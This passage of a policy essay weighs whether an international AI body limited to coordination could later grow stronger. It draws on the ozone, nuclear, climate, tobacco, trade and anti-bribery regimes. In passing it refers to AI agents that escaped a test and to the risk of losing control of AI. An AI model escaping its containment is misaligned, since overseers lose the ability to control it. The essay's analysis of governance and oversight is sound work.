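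The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law, and Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The accord would have been a useful first draft if Congress made the four layers compulsory, but politicians might instead cite it as a reason not to legislate.

### Starting weak and strengthening later

Supporters of an AI body limited to coordination often reply that strong institutions began as weak ones. Chayes and Chayes describe a common strategy of starting with light obligations ("a low obligational ante") and increasing them as members gain experience.

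The ozone treaties are the best example. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required little more than cooperation on research and information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by that year. *Lessons for COP30* reports that the world has now phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

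Downs and colleagues doubt that the treaty deserves all the credit, citing research suggesting that the original protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. The later phase-out went much further, but by then the treaty also had trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries, so the phase-out is weak evidence that coordination alone works.

The International Atomic Energy Agency took much longer to gain strong powers. States founded it in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly widened its inspection role in 1970, but it gained the power to look properly for undeclared nuclear work only after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme. At least five more countries built nuclear weapons in the 40 years after the agency's founding. That is far fewer than the 15 to 25 nuclear powers President Kennedy feared might exist by the 1970s, so even a slow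 and incomplete system may have helped.

Climate negotiations began with a similar framework treaty in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Every country that stayed in met its first target, some by buying credits from others, yet global emissions kept rising. This is almost exactly what Downs and colleagues mean by good compliance with a shallow agreement. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country choose its own target.

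Tobacco control is an intermediate case. Governments adopted a framework convention in 2003, and *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes that a protocol on illegal trade followed in 2012 and came into force in 2018.

| Regime | Weak start | Stronger rules | Years taken | Same pace from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1985 | Full phase-out agreed in 1990 | 5 | 2032 |
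| Tobacco | 2003 | Protocol in force in 2018 | 15 | 2042 |
| Nuclear inspection | 1957 | Additional Protocol approved in 1997 | 40 | 2067 |
| Climate | 1992 | Binding targets in 1997, later replaced by voluntary ones | Never lasted | — |

Gradually strengthening the body at a normal diplomatic pace is probably too slow for the most dangerous systems. Even if it took only five years, as it did with the ozone treaties, 15 new generations of models would appear in that time at a rate of one every four months. Frontier models also lack the kind of cheap substitute that CFCs had.

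States could make later changes to a treaty faster by agreeing on the procedure at the start. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members lower a compute threshold or make an audit compulsory in the same way. But states would be giving the body a power to act from the beginning, even if it did not use that power for years, so the United States and China might well refuse.

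Another option, which Downs and colleagues suggest, is to admit only states that will rarely need to break the rules, so that the members can set and enforce stricter ones. They don't know whether governments have to choose between strong rules and wide membership. The World Trade Organization became stronger with a large membership. Under the older trade system, members had authorised retaliation only once, because the accused country could block a decision. From 1995, approval was automatic unless every member objected. The United States then used another veto to block the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing country has been able to stall a case by appealing to a court that can't sit.

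But insisting on a strong treaty immediately risks ending up with no treaty. Talks on a UN treaty against plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025 because countries could not agree even on the basics, as Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* recounts. A modest AI body would at least exist while governments argued about giving it more power.

### The best case for coordination alone

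Coordination can begin quickly. The Finnish-Norwegian call, the White House accord and the Paris Call were all produced within about four months of the Hugging Face attack in July. None of them is binding, but negotiators would hardly have agreed on a first draft of a binding treaty by then. A coordinating body could also use that time to work on problems from the first payoff table, which a good standard would mostly solve.

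A body limited to coordination could attract governments that would refuse inspections. Wide participation is more valuable for incident reports than for restrictions. Without it, a country outside the system may never send a warning about an incident. Hoffman and colleagues found some evidence that treaties negotiated in larger forums had less effect, possibly because governments weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

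Shared evidence may be the most important benefit of coordination. American and Chinese officials are more likely to accept a finding if their own scientists helped to produce it. A shared account of how agents escaped a test would help every developer, and a shared assessment of the chance of losing control could do more than inspections or fines to change what governments think they gain by racing.

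The strongest argument for a body limited to coordination is that national law can supply the penalties. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, countries must make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials, and national prosecutors enforce the rule. In 2008 Siemens agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities over bribery. IPS Journal recommends the convention's principle of "functional equivalence", which lets countries use different laws as long as they achieve comparable results. This would suit AI, since the United States, the EU and China are unlikely to pass the same law. But the convention also has peer reviews, so it goes somewhat beyond coordination.

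An AI body could use the same division of labour for containment as international bodies in aviation and banking. It would write a precise standard, and each government would make it compulsory, inspect its own developers and fine those that cheated. The international body would not need to punish anyone. This could work even between rivals, because each government would be protecting its own people as well as foreigners.

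A coordinating body would need governments to have competent regulators. IPS Journal points out that the Basel Committee works because it brings together bank supervisors with similar responsibilities, whereas few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries can't investigate or penalise companies. A coordinating body could help train regulators and lend them technical staff, the kind of support Chayes and Chayes recommend. Most countries would need this support only to supervise how people use AI, but the United States and China would need regulators able to inspect a frontier developer and willing to delay its next model.
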